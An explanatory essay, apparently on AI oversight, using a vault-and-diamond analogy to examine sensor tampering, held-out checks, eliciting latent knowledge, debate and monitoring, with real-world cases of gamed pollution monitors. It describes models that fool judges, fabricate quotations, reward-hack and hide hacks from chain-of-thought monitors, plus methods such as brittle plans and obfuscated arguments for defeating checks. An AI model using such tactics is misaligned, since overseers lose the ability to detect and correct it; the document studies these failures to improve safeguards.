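If a randomly chosen plan has a 10% chance of fooling each sensor, and the sensors fail independently, it has a one in ten billion chance of fooling ten of them. Extra sensors also help against a planner that is good at tampering. The screen needs to work about 96% of the time to beat a lock-down that scores 0.95. If it fools any single sensor 99% of the time, it fools four together 96.1% of the time and five together 95.1% of the time, so the owners need five sensors. If better thieves reduce the lock-down's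 score to 0.80, the owners need 22.

### Failures that coincide

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose all ten sensors send their readings to one display, and 1% of plans make the display show good readings whatever the sensors detect. The chance that a random plan fools the owners is then

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 1%

This is a hundred million times the earlier figure. Engineers call a single fault that defeats several safeguards at once a *common-cause failure*.

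| Sensors | Chance of fooling all, no shared parts | Chance with a shared display |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.0% |

After the third sensor, the owners would do better to buy a second display with its own wiring.

These figures are for plans chosen at random. If 1% of plans control the display, a planner that compares 1,000 plans is almost certain to find one, and will favour it because all ten sensors give good readings. A search therefore tends to find the cases where the sensors fail together, even if those cases are rare in normal use.

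Sensors of the same kind are especially likely to share a weakness. A large screen can block two neighbouring cameras, and a good fake diamond can look real on any number of cameras. Adding a scale would expose the fake unless it also had the right weight.

### When several sources reveal the truth

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) examines when extra sources of information let an agent learn the true value of outcomes. The agent moves between a finite number of situations, called states. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, but in some states the agent may observe a false one. The paper measures the agent's *regret*, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knows everything from the start.

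If the agent has only its own observed reward, and any kind of corruption is possible, no strategy is guaranteed to do well. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world. Wherever the true reward is r in the first, it is 1 − r in the second, and the corruption differs so that the observed rewards are identical. The agent can't tell which world it is in, so it behaves the same in both. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t, so any strategy that does well in one does badly in the other. Therefore, every strategy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible strategy. In the vault's mirror world, the camera would show a diamond exactly when the diamond is gone, and the agent could not rule this out by watching more footage.

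Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, since unlimited corruption removes any connection between observed and true reward. Their next result is more worrying because it holds even when at most two states are corrupt, high rewards are common, and the agent can go to any state and stay there. With 100 states that might be corrupt, an agent that maximises observed reward can lose 99% of the reward available at each step, and so can an agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about the true reward. Both agents learn about a state only while they are in it, so if the observed reward there is too high, nothing they observe elsewhere contradicts it.

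The remedy is to let the agent learn about a state from other states. Suppose there are two states, A and B, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one of them gives the agent false reports. If the agent hears about A only in A and about B only in B, and the reports put A at 0 and B at 1, three possibilities remain:

- both reports are true;
- the report in B is false, and both states are worth 0;
- the report in A is false, and both states are worth 1.

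If the agent receives reports about both states in each place, and they all agree that A is worth 0 and B is worth 1, then those values must be correct. Any other values would require false reports in both places, which the assumption rules out.

Suppose at most q states give false reports. The agent can learn every true reward if it gets reports about each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, a majority vote gives the right answer. For example, if up to two states give false reports, five reports are enough because at least three are true.

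By the same reasoning, five sensors can settle whether the diamond is there if a plan can fool at most two of them. But the theorem assumes this limit, while a planner searches for plans that break it. If the five sensors share a display, one plan can corrupt all five reports. A single safe source would avoid this problem. Everitt and colleagues suggest giving the agent careful human evaluations when it is back in the laboratory, where its designers have made corruption virtually impossible. The vault's owners would need a report that no plan could corrupt, which is a much stronger requirement than adding another guard.

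The theorem also assumes that the agent can always get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. That assumption fails if a stolen diamond can't be recovered. Learning could also be slow. With ten states, four actions and an average journey of at most three steps between any two states, the proof guarantees only that a randomly wandering agent will need at most about 49 million steps on average to finish learning.

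### Sensors outside the score

Another option is to leave a sensor out of the planner's score and use it only as a check. Suppose the score depends on the camera, and the owners use the scale as the check. A tampering plan that puts up a screen and one that also puts a weight on the scale produce the same footage, so they get the same score. But if adding the weight makes the screen even slightly less likely to work, the planner will choose the plan without it. The scale will then show an empty pedestal while the camera shows a diamond. If the predictor also forecasts the scale's reading, the owners can spot the mismatch before they run the plan.

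A scale left out of the planner's score can expose camera tampering even if the planner's predictor includes the scale, because fooling the scale does not raise the score. This check fails if a plan that fools the scored sensors also happens to fool the held-out one, as a large screen would with two neighbouring cameras. Adding more cameras to the score can make this more likely, because making a convincing fake diamond, which may also fool the held-out sensor, may become easier than deceiving each camera separately. A held-out sensor is therefore most useful if it measures something different from the sensors in the score. It is less effective against a thief, who has a reason to fool the owners and will deliberately put a weight on the scale.

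The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") describes how a held-out sensor can lose its independence. In the version it considers, people check the extra readings before labeling examples to train a *reporter*, an added part of the predictor that answers questions about what is happening. The system might detect the extra sensors or infer their locations from the owners' past actions. It could then learn to predict what all the sensors will show and what a person would conclude from them. It could include a sensor in these predictions without establishing that the sensor exists.

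The same leak could affect the vault's planner. If people consult the scale when they rate plans, and the scorer learns from their ratings, the score depends indirectly on the scale. A plan can then score higher by causing a false reading on the scale. The owners could keep the scale out of the training data, but a predictor that has learned how people guard valuables might still predict that there is one, so it is more reliable to keep the scale's readings away from the scorer.

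### Sensors that do not exist

Real sensors cost money, and a plan can interfere with them. Another proposal is to predict the readings of sensors that nobody has built. The owners first install cameras, microphones and other instruments in randomly chosen places, and train a model to predict a sensor's reading from its description. They can then use the model to predict what a camera in the far corner would show, or what a microphone behind the pedestal would record. A screen in front of the real camera might be obvious in the views predicted for thousands of imaginary cameras.

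Every sensor in the training data was real, so the model may have learned to predict what will appear in the records once somebody has typed in a sensor's description, according to the Alignment Research Center. If the model's other evidence shows that no such sensor exists, the description suggests only that something odd is going on with the records, and the prediction may have nothing to do with the room. Making the model assume that the sensor exists could also go wrong, because the assumption contradicts that evidence and might lead to very strange predictions.

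The owners could ask the model what light will pass through a given point, and from which direction, instead of what a camera will record. This question has an answer whether or not there is a camera at that point. But the training answers must still come from real instruments or people's estimates, and the model may learn to predict those readings or estimates instead of the light.

Even a model that correctly predicted what an imaginary camera would show might not help. Suppose a plan involves searching the room and tampering with every sensor found. If the imaginary camera had existed, it would have been tampered with too, so the correct prediction is a picture of a safe diamond.

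Some fakes could produce the same readings as the real object on every sensor, so adding sensors would not expose them. The Alignment Research Center imagines an army of tiny machines that take apart the objects in a room and replace them with copies. If somebody broke a fake egg, the machines would imitate the sound and produce a yolk, so a later experiment would not expose them either. The Center claims only that such failures are possible, and it accepts that extra sensors may work in practice. Its examples are good reasons to doubt that extra sensors can guarantee detection, but they don't show that a scale under the pedestal isn't worth adding.

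### How a check is used up

Suppose the owners audit each plan with held-out sensors, and the audit catches 95% of tampering plans and passes every honest one. If the owners shut the project down at the first rejection, the chance that they run a tampering plan is at most 5%. If they instead replace each rejected plan with a new one from the planner, they keep searching until one passes.

Let m be the share of the planner's proposals that tamper, and suppose the audit has the same chance of catching each one. If the owners keep searching, the chance that the plan they finally accept tampers is

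0.05m / (0.05m + 1 − m)

| Proposals that tamper | Chance of running a tampering plan if the owners stop at the first rejection | Chance if they search until a plan passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 31% |
| 99% | 5.0% | 83% |
| 100% | 5.0% | 100% |

The audit works well when tampering is rare. When every proposal tampers, the owners reject 19 plans on average and run the twentieth.

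A rejection should also make the owners trust the next plan less. Suppose they think it equally likely that their planner tampers in 1% or in 99% of its proposals. If the first plan passes the audit, the chance that it tampers is 4.8%. If the first plan fails and the second passes, the chance that the second tampers is 71%. The audit is as accurate as before, but the failure has made it very likely that their planner is the one that tampers in 99% of its proposals.

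The calculation may still be too optimistic, because it assumes that the catch rate stays at 95%. The plans that pass might be the ones that make both the camera and the scale give misleading readings. If the owners adjust the planner after each rejection until the rejections stop, they may end up with a planner that proposes only such plans. They would then have optimised against the scale, even though the score never included its readings. It would be safer to treat a rejection as a reason to redesign the system, and to save other held-out sensors for checking the new design.

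### Unwatched days in the United States

Air-pollution monitoring shows how people respond to a similar problem. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses ground monitors to decide whether counties meet the legal limits for particulate matter, or small particles in the air. The EPA estimated in 1993 that a monitor cost about $41,000 a year to run every day and $21,000 to run every sixth day. Many sites therefore took readings on one day in six, and the EPA published the dates in advance.

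*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used a NASA satellite to compare pollution on monitored days, which came every sixth day, with pollution on unmonitored days. The satellite passes over at about 10:30 each morning and measures how much sunlight is blocked by particles in the air, in squares 10 km across. It served as a held-out sensor because its readings didn't affect a county's legal status. A six-day cycle doesn't match the working week or the seasons, so monitoring would be the only obvious reason for the air to be cleaner every sixth day.

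Zou studied 1,193 sites in 563 counties that measured air pollution every sixth day. From 2001 to 2013, pollution around these sites was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and it was close to zero when pollution had been far below the limit. Zou found no gap at sites with daily monitoring. When 490 of the six-day sites closed, the gap around them disappeared, although the EPA's calendar still marked the same days for monitoring.

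After these closures, pollution rose on the days that had been monitored and changed little on the others. This suggests that polluters had cut back on monitored days without making up for it later. Local governments probably helped, since on monitored days they were 10% more likely to issue a pollution warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy.

The monitors reported the air correctly on the days they ran, so this is closer to gaming than to tampering. But the shared calendar had the same effect as the vault's shared display, because more monitors on the same schedule would have missed the same dirty days. More frequent readings seem to have helped. At sites with readings every third day, the gap was below 0.3%, too small to distinguish from zero.

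Zou could detect a 1.6% gap with the satellite data because they covered 13 years and many places. The same data couldn't have shown whether a particular county cheated on a particular day. The vault's owners have one diamond, so they need a held-out sensor that is reliable in a single case.

### Automatic monitors in China

In China, local officials' promotions depended partly on air quality, and until 2012 or later their own governments reported the measurements. A city usually had several monitoring stations, but one environmental bureau collected their readings and sent them to the central government, which did not validate them. The bureau could leave out the worst hours or report a lower number, no matter how many stations the city had.

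The central government then automated the system, so that readings went to it directly in real time. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compares reported levels of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, at 654 stations just before and just after automation. According to the paper, the equipment for measuring PM10 stayed the same, so new instruments can't explain a sudden change in the readings.

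After automation, reported PM10 jumped by an average of 35 micrograms per cubic metre across the 123 cities in the study, or 35% of the average post-automation level. Satellite measurements showed no jump, so the air had probably not become dirtier. Some cities automated before their deadline and might have chosen a time of year that hid the change. Among cities that waited for the deadline, the jump was larger, at 57 micrograms.

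Greenstone and colleagues also estimated the jump separately for 74 cities. It was positive and statistically significant in 33, and more than 75 micrograms in 12. Cities with dirtier air had under-reported more. This fits the earlier calculation that tampering becomes more attractive as the honest task gets harder, although a correlation between cities can't prove that this was why they under-reported.

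Automation removed the bureau's control over the numbers, and the new system could flag stations whose readings disagreed with their neighbours', but officials could still change the air around a monitor. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses satellite data to compare areas near automated monitors with areas farther away, and finds that automation reduced pollution near the monitors by 3.2% relative to the other areas. According to a summary of the study in the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's *Public Policy Bulletin* (2025), the effect on whole cities was small and statistically insignificant. The summary also reports that industrial activity became 10.1% less likely within 3 km of a monitor, and that the air near monitors became more humid.

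The humidity may have come from spraying water, which Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) describe in *Strategic Capture of Monitors* as a common way to lower a station's readings. They also report that officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. In 2016 the central government tried to prevent such interference by handing nearly all the stations to six private firms, which it chose and paid itself.

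The cities found another way to influence the readings. Fisman and colleagues looked at the other contracts that local governments gave these six firms. After the reform, a city became 16.6 percentage points more likely to give a contract in any quarter to the firm that ran the city's stations, compared with a starting rate of 12.5%. Once a city had signed such a contract, its stations reported 3.3% to 5% less pollution, but the satellite measurements didn't change. The cities weren't chosen at random, so something else could have lowered the readings, but the readings weren't falling before the contracts. Local authorities also penalised fewer factories within 15 km of a station for air pollution, relative to factories 30 to 45 km away.

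The extra monitoring still did some good. Fisman and colleagues cite an estimate by Axbard and Deng that real-time monitoring reduced PM2.5, the finest particles, by 0.42 to 0.86 micrograms per cubic metre. But they calculate that, among cities that started with more pollution, PM2.5 fell by about 0.56 micrograms less in those that contracted with their own monitoring firm. The comparison is rough, but the difference is large enough to cancel most or all of the benefit.

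## How far do adversarial checks help?

A scale under the pedestal measures the same thing whatever plan the vault is running. The owners could also use an *adversarial check*, in which a person or a model tries to show that a good-looking result is false. For example, they might ask a second AI to prove that the diamond on their screen isn't in the room, and reward it only if it succeeds.

Unlike a held-out sensor, a checker can study a plan before deciding where to look. But somebody still has to judge its evidence. Rewarding a checker for convincing evidence encourages it to invent problems as well as find real ones.

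### Experiments proposed by a second AI

The Alignment Research Center considers asking a second AI to design an experiment that would show the owners they are mistaken. The second AI might guide them through building an X-ray machine that would reveal an empty room behind the picture of a diamond. In the best case, the owners can run the experiment themselves and its result is hard to explain away.

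It may be that no experiment reveals the problem. If the plan has corrupted every instrument that could record the result, the X-ray image will also show a diamond. The plan may also have corrupted the actuators, so that the owners believe they are running the experiment while they watch something else. The owners could insist on using the same sensors and actuators as the first AI, because an AI that corrupted those would cripple itself. But the AI may have built other tools, or copies of itself, and no longer need the originals. It could also make the video look innocent to people while hiding the information it needs in the details. Or it might accept losing them if it had nothing left to observe.

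The other worry is that a capable second AI could use its experiment to fake alarming evidence in a vault where nothing had been tampered with, for instance by rigging the X-ray machine to show an empty pedestal. If it can do this in any vault, its evidence doesn't help the owners tell which vaults have been tampered with. They could allow only experiments they fully understand, but then they would be relying on their own ingenuity against a much more capable manipulator.

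Exposing tampering may take fewer steps than faking evidence of it from scratch. If so, the owners could look for the shortest sequence of actions that makes the room look suspicious, and distrust it if that sequence is short. To show how this rule can fail, the Alignment Research Center supposes that 10N + 100 steps of tampering take N steps to undo. Suppose also that faking evidence in an honest room takes 200 steps.

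| Steps spent tampering | Steps needed to make the room look suspicious |
|---|---|
| 0 (honest room) | 200, by faking the evidence |
| 200 | 10, by undoing the tampering |
| 1,100 | 100 |
| 2,100 | 200 |
| 3,100 | 300 |

The most heavily tampered room looks the safest, unless the 200-step fake also works there, in which case it looks exactly as safe as the untampered room. The Center puts the crossing point at 1,100 steps, but if a fake takes 200 steps, the crossing point is 2,100. The numbers are invented, so the example shows only that the rule can fail. The rule would work against a planner that can act for only 500 steps, because its tampering would take at most 40 steps to undo.

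### Plans that resemble visible tampering

A plan that tampers secretly may resemble one that tampers in plain sight. A plan that shows the camera a false picture has to specify that picture. A slightly different plan might get a detail wrong, and the footage would then show something impossible, such as a diamond hanging in mid-air. The owners could therefore make small changes to a plan, forecast the footage for each altered version, and reject the original if any version shows an obvious fake, all without understanding how the trick worked. They could also stop a plan halfway and examine the room, since secret and visible tampering may begin with the same steps.

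This fails if the plan is brittle, meaning that any small change stops it from tampering at all. The Alignment Research Center gives an extreme example based on a hash, a short code computed from a long message. Changing any part of the message almost certainly changes the hash. The plan's first action is to install a device that cuts the power unless the hash of the next 50,000 actions has a particular value. Changing action 34,279 might otherwise have put a visible flaw in the picture, but now it makes the device cut the power, so the altered plan does no tampering. A plan can also be brittle without such a device. In a chaotic environment, a change at step 17 may affect which actions are possible at step 140, so the early steps have to match the later ones.

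The cross-entropy method should have difficulty finding brittle plans, because it favours plans whose neighbours also score well. A planner that could find them by reasoning would not have this difficulty. The owners could also make the problem worse by using the check to choose between plans, because they would reject plans whose tampering they can recognise and keep the brittle ones.

### Debate

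In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two AI systems should argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. The hope is that the judge will have to settle only one small point. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one system has written a large change to a program and its opponent objects that one function returns a wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes a step that relies on a software library. The argument narrows to which version of the library is in use, which the judge can look up without understanding the rest of the program.

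If the vault's screen worked perfectly, a critic would find nothing wrong with the footage. But the critic could point to the command that raises the screen, and the owners could test that actuator by itself. Debate is therefore most promising for plans whose parts people can check one at a time, even if nobody can follow the whole plan.

A dishonest debater can defeat this procedure by splitting a false claim into parts so that neither side can tell which part is false. For example, a quick test can show both debaters that the product of two very large primes isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime anyway, divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but has to guess which. If it guesses wrong, it disputes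 a true claim and loses. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*, and according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, it arose naturally in earlier experiments.

### An opponent that only has to estimate

Their answer, *prover-estimator debate*, does not require the opponent to find the flaw. A *prover* breaks its claim into parts, and an *estimator* gives the probability that each part is true. The prover then picks one part and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. It breaks that part down further, and the debate continues until the parts are simple enough for a person to judge. In each round, the prover gains points in proportion to the estimator's error if the prover was right about the direction, and loses points if it was wrong.

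Suppose exactly one of ten parts is false and neither the prover nor the estimator can identify it. The estimator can report this and give each part a 90% chance of being true. Whichever part the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01. The prover gains little this way, so its score depends mainly on whether its original claim agrees with the estimator's first estimate.

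A drawback is that some correct arguments also lose. An argument is *ρ-stable* if its conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong whenever each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the prover claims that most do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. A proof with ten essential steps has a ρ of 10, because an error in any step invalidates it.

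In a debate with d levels, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an average score of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). With three levels, this minimum is 1/256 for the drug argument but only 1/10,000 for the proof, so training would need many more debates to learn from the proof. Even an honest prover may lose if its argument is less stable than the protocol allows for. But a dishonest prover gains nothing from an unstable argument, because the estimator can still win.

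Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a corrected version in July 2026, after three of them found and fixed an error in the main theorem. The estimator's computation still grows about eightfold with each extra part, so every claim must have few parts. The guarantee concerns average rewards in training, so a judge can still get an individual debate wrong. The theorem also assumes that the human judgements at the end are correct, which the vault's owners can't rely on if the plan involves tampering with everything they would look at.

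### Do judges become more accurate?

Experiments with real judges have had mixed results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on scientific and technical topics that few of them were likely to know well. About half started with a false general belief about their topic. In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The table compares accuracy before and after a debate, where guessing would score 50%.

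| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Individual people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people, by weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 was not statistically significant. Accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8% among people who heard from a single model, which argued for one answer whether or not it was right. An opponent therefore seems to help, but people who had read a debate were still wrong 42% of the time. When their confidence was at least 85 out of 100, they were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of their judgements were that confident.

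*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19. Debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3. But AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5% accurate with debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for why AI judges vary so much. A strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic agreed or objected, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five model pairings, adding the critic reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved by 7 to 10 percentage points.

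In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Neither was true in the other two pairings. One of the judges in those two did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. It summarised the critic's objection instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that owners should test both the critic and the judge before relying on them. Owners may not need a full debate, since the critic's opening statement produced nearly all the benefit.

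### Training a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained models to win, which those experiments did not do. One model wrote solutions to hard mathematics problems and was rewarded according to the verdict of a weaker model that stayed fixed throughout. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to monitor the training.

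Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge, and rewards kept rising while accuracy fell. The solver added comments to its solutions as if the judge or a critic had written them. 30% of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of cases. The judge's reviews shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

The researchers then trained the same model to play the critic as well, with a reward of 1 minus the solver's. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, up from 72.6% without the critic, and no longer collapsed afterwards. The critic closed about 45% of the gap to training on the correct answers, which reached 77.3%.

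The critic learned to fool the judge too. In early trials without a length limit, it won almost every time by writing at great length. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic routinely made up quotations from the solutions. In the main experiments, limits of up to 150 words kept the game balanced but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will teach models to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. In early experiments, critics that did not learn alongside the solver gave no better results than having no critic.

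### Training against a detector

A developer with a good detector of cheating may want to penalise whatever it finds. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the incentives this creates when the detector is imperfect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cheating raises an agent's chance of completing a task from 40% to 90%. A completed task earns 1 point, and getting caught costs 2 points. If c is the chance of getting caught, cheating pays when

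0.9 − 2c > 0.4

or when c is below 25%. A detector that catches 30% of cheating is good enough at first. But training also favours the kinds of cheating that the detector misses, and if it comes to catch only 20%, cheating pays again. More training can then make the system less safe. Baum adds that an agent may learn to obey the rules only in situations it recognises as safety training.

Developers often look for cheating in a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it acts. OpenAI's 2025 study *CoT Monitoring* tested this during the training of an advanced reasoning model, using another model, GPT-4o, with simple instructions as the monitor. The monitor caught cheating on programming tasks much better when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the agent's actions and outputs, because the agent often wrote out its plan to cheat.

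A later accident at Google shows how a developer can lose this evidence. In a small training run that wasn't part of any released model, a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

| What Google measured | Change over the training run |
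|---|---|
| Wording about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Reading only the reasoning would have suggested that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had probably risen by about a quarter. If the signs of hacking in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of hacks, silent hacks became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, open talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause of the drop in open talk.

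### Measuring with a check or training on it

A detector can be useful for measuring cheating but bad as a training signal. Suppose 20 runs in 100 involve cheating, 15 openly and 5 silently, and the detector catches only the open kind. It correctly shows that at least 15% of runs involve cheating. Now suppose the developer trains the model with a penalty for each detection until there are no more. The model may have stopped cheating, or it may be cheating silently in all 20 runs. The detector finds nothing in either case, because its output was part of the score that the model learned to improve.

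If a detector shows that agents are exploiting a faulty test, developers can still repair the test, which removes the opportunity without rewarding agents for hiding what they do. If they do train on a detector's verdicts, they need a separate measure that doesn't influence training. Kenton and colleagues could see that their solver was fooling the judge only because they had kept the correct answers out of the reward. The vault's owners don't have the correct answers, so they would need a trusted held-out sensor, or a practice vault that they can open and inspect.

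## Can the predictor be trained to report what it knows?

A critic has to discover the tampering in the vault from outside, but the predictor may already contain information about it. To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after a screen goes up in front of it, the predictor has to model how the screen affects the image. Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must therefore know, in some sense, that the camera no longer shows the room. They look for a way to get the predictor to report this, a problem they call *eliciting latent knowledge*.

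If the predictor answered honestly, the owners would not need to understand a plan to know whether it would protect the diamond. They could ask of each plan, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", and reject it if the answer was no. In the earlier example, they would reject the screen despite its predicted score of 0.99, and the planner would choose the lock-down.

### Two reporters with the same training score

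The answers would come from a reporter, which shares the part of the predictor that works out what is happening but produces answers instead of footage. To train it, the owners could let a weak AI run the vault, so that people can follow everything that happens. The weak AI sometimes tampers with the camera, but so clumsily that anyone can see it. People answer questions about these episodes, and the reporter learns to give the same answers. The owners hope it will still answer correctly when a stronger planner does things that people can't follow.

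To find out what might go wrong, Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor reasons with a *Bayes net*, a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend on which others. The predictor fills in the early footage and the planned commands, calculates probabilities for the other variables, and reads off the later footage. In this setup, people also reason with a Bayes net, but theirs has different variables.

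The owners want the reporter to be a *direct translator*, which looks up the predictor's variables and converts them into human ones. For example, people may have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "abroad", while the predictor has a variable for every point in space that records what is there. The translator finds the point that holds the diamond and reports the matching value of the human variable.

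Training may instead produce a *human simulator*. This reporter takes only the footage and the commands from the predictor, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude. If z is the predictor's whole internal state, v the footage and a the commands, the two reporters are

direct translator: answer = T(z)

human simulator: answer = H(v, a)

The training labels are also H(v, a), because people produced them from the footage and the commands. When people are right, T(z) gives the same answers, so both reporters get a perfect score. They differ only in cases that nobody could label correctly.

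| Plan | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lock-down | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Theft behind a crooked screen | No | No | No | Yes |
| Theft behind a perfect screen | No | No | Yes | No |

If people make mistakes in the labels, the human simulator does better in training because it copies the mistakes. If training produces a human simulator, the new check doesn't help the owners, because the perfect screen passes it and the planner still chooses the screen.

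### Better labels

Christiano and colleagues test ideas with a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible world where that method produces a bad reporter. One such world, however unlikely, is enough to reject the method.

The builder might first have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator considers numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer will also say nothing is wrong, which contradicts the operator's label, so training will penalise it.

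The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter gets a label wrong only when the operator's trick also fools the predictor, in which case a direct translator would get it wrong too. But the imitating reporter would miss an attack based on a property of transistors that people have never discovered.

AI assistants could help people discover such things. Christiano and colleagues accept for the sake of argument that the assistants would be honest, but object that this approach could require too much computation. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, may reach an accurate model with far less computation than any process of experiment and explanation. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold could take much less computation than training one that can also explain why a particular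 protein folds as it does. A method that needs far more computation than the predictor itself would not be competitive, and on a smaller computing budget some of what the predictor has learned would remain unexplained. The reporter could then imitate the best-informed people that the budget allows.

A more speculative idea, *imitative generalisation*, is to search for the change to people's own picture of the world that would most improve their predictions of the footage. People then use the improved picture, rather than an explanation, to operate the vault and label the results. This works only if the improved picture still includes the concept of a diamond.

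As described earlier, labels from people who have seen the readings of held-out sensors have a weakness, because the reporter can learn to predict those readings too. The Alignment Research Center thinks this need not take much more computation than imitating someone who saw only the main camera.

### When the predictor has no word for "diamond"

The model that predicts the footage best might describe the vault entirely in terms of atoms, with no variables for diamonds, robbers or cameras. People using it could predict every frame without being able to tell whether the diamond was there. Christiano and colleagues call this kind of difference between the predictor's concepts and ours an *ontology mismatch*.

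Even if the predictor models the world as atoms, a translator that only looks for a diamond's arrangement of carbon atoms on the pedestal can't tell whether the original diamond is still there, because a thief could have swapped it for another real one of the same size and cut. To report the theft, the translator would have to follow the original atoms through the night and out of the door. Either someone has to write all this into the definition of "the diamond is still there", or the translator has to learn it in training.

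Christiano and colleagues use the example of atoms mainly as a simple illustration and doubt that real mismatches will look like this. A model might also work at a higher level than we do, and forecast a society from principles that don't involve what any individual believes or wants. They worry most about models whose parts correspond to nothing a person would recognise as a concept. Large language models already contain a lot of computation that nobody can interpret, though they may mostly use human concepts in a form we haven't learned to read.

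It may be possible to overcome a mismatch. Christiano and colleagues compare it to receiving the program that runs our universe, along with a way to watch ourselves in the output. Writing that program ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but finding which parts of it were people and tables would perhaps take only a few, because the right match would be obvious once somebody found it. But they can't yet describe how people would recognise the right match for any model they might receive. Without that, they still have the original problem of telling a translator from a simulator.

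The Alignment Research Center suspects in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that better data will not be enough. It expects that training will also have to take account of a reporter's internal structure.

### Penalising the wrong reporter

If two reporters score equally well, a small penalty can decide between them. A penalty on complexity might favour a direct translator over a human simulator, because the translator needs only a definition of each concept in the predictor's terms, while the simulator needs a complete model of how people reason. But the definitions get longer as the predictor's model moves further from ours, and the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so past some point the human simulator is simpler.

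Penalising computation has a similar problem. Suppose that imitating a person takes 10¹² steps, and translating takes one step for each variable in the predictor. Translating then takes a thousandth as many steps as imitating if the predictor has 10⁹ variables, but ten times as many if it has 10¹³.

These invented figures may make the translator look worse than it is, because it can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made. A human simulator has to make its own inferences, some of which are extremely hard. The penalty might work if the owners could find training questions that were hard for the simulator to answer but whose answers the translator could easily look up in the predictor. Asking about the contents of an encrypted message wouldn't help, because the predictor couldn't decrypt it either. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that suitable questions exist, and they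 regard this as one of the more hopeful directions.

A penalty for using variables that the predictor computes late should favour a direct translator over a human simulator, because the simulator needs the final footage, which the predictor computes last. Suppose a robber puts up a screen and takes the diamond, and hours later the screen tears. A direct translator can answer once the predictor has computed that the theft occurs, but a human simulator also needs the later footage to determine whether the theft will be visible.

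The breaker responds with a more careful robber, who first tampers with the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether the robber will take it. A reporter that stops at this point and answers "safe" uses earlier variables than an honest reporter.

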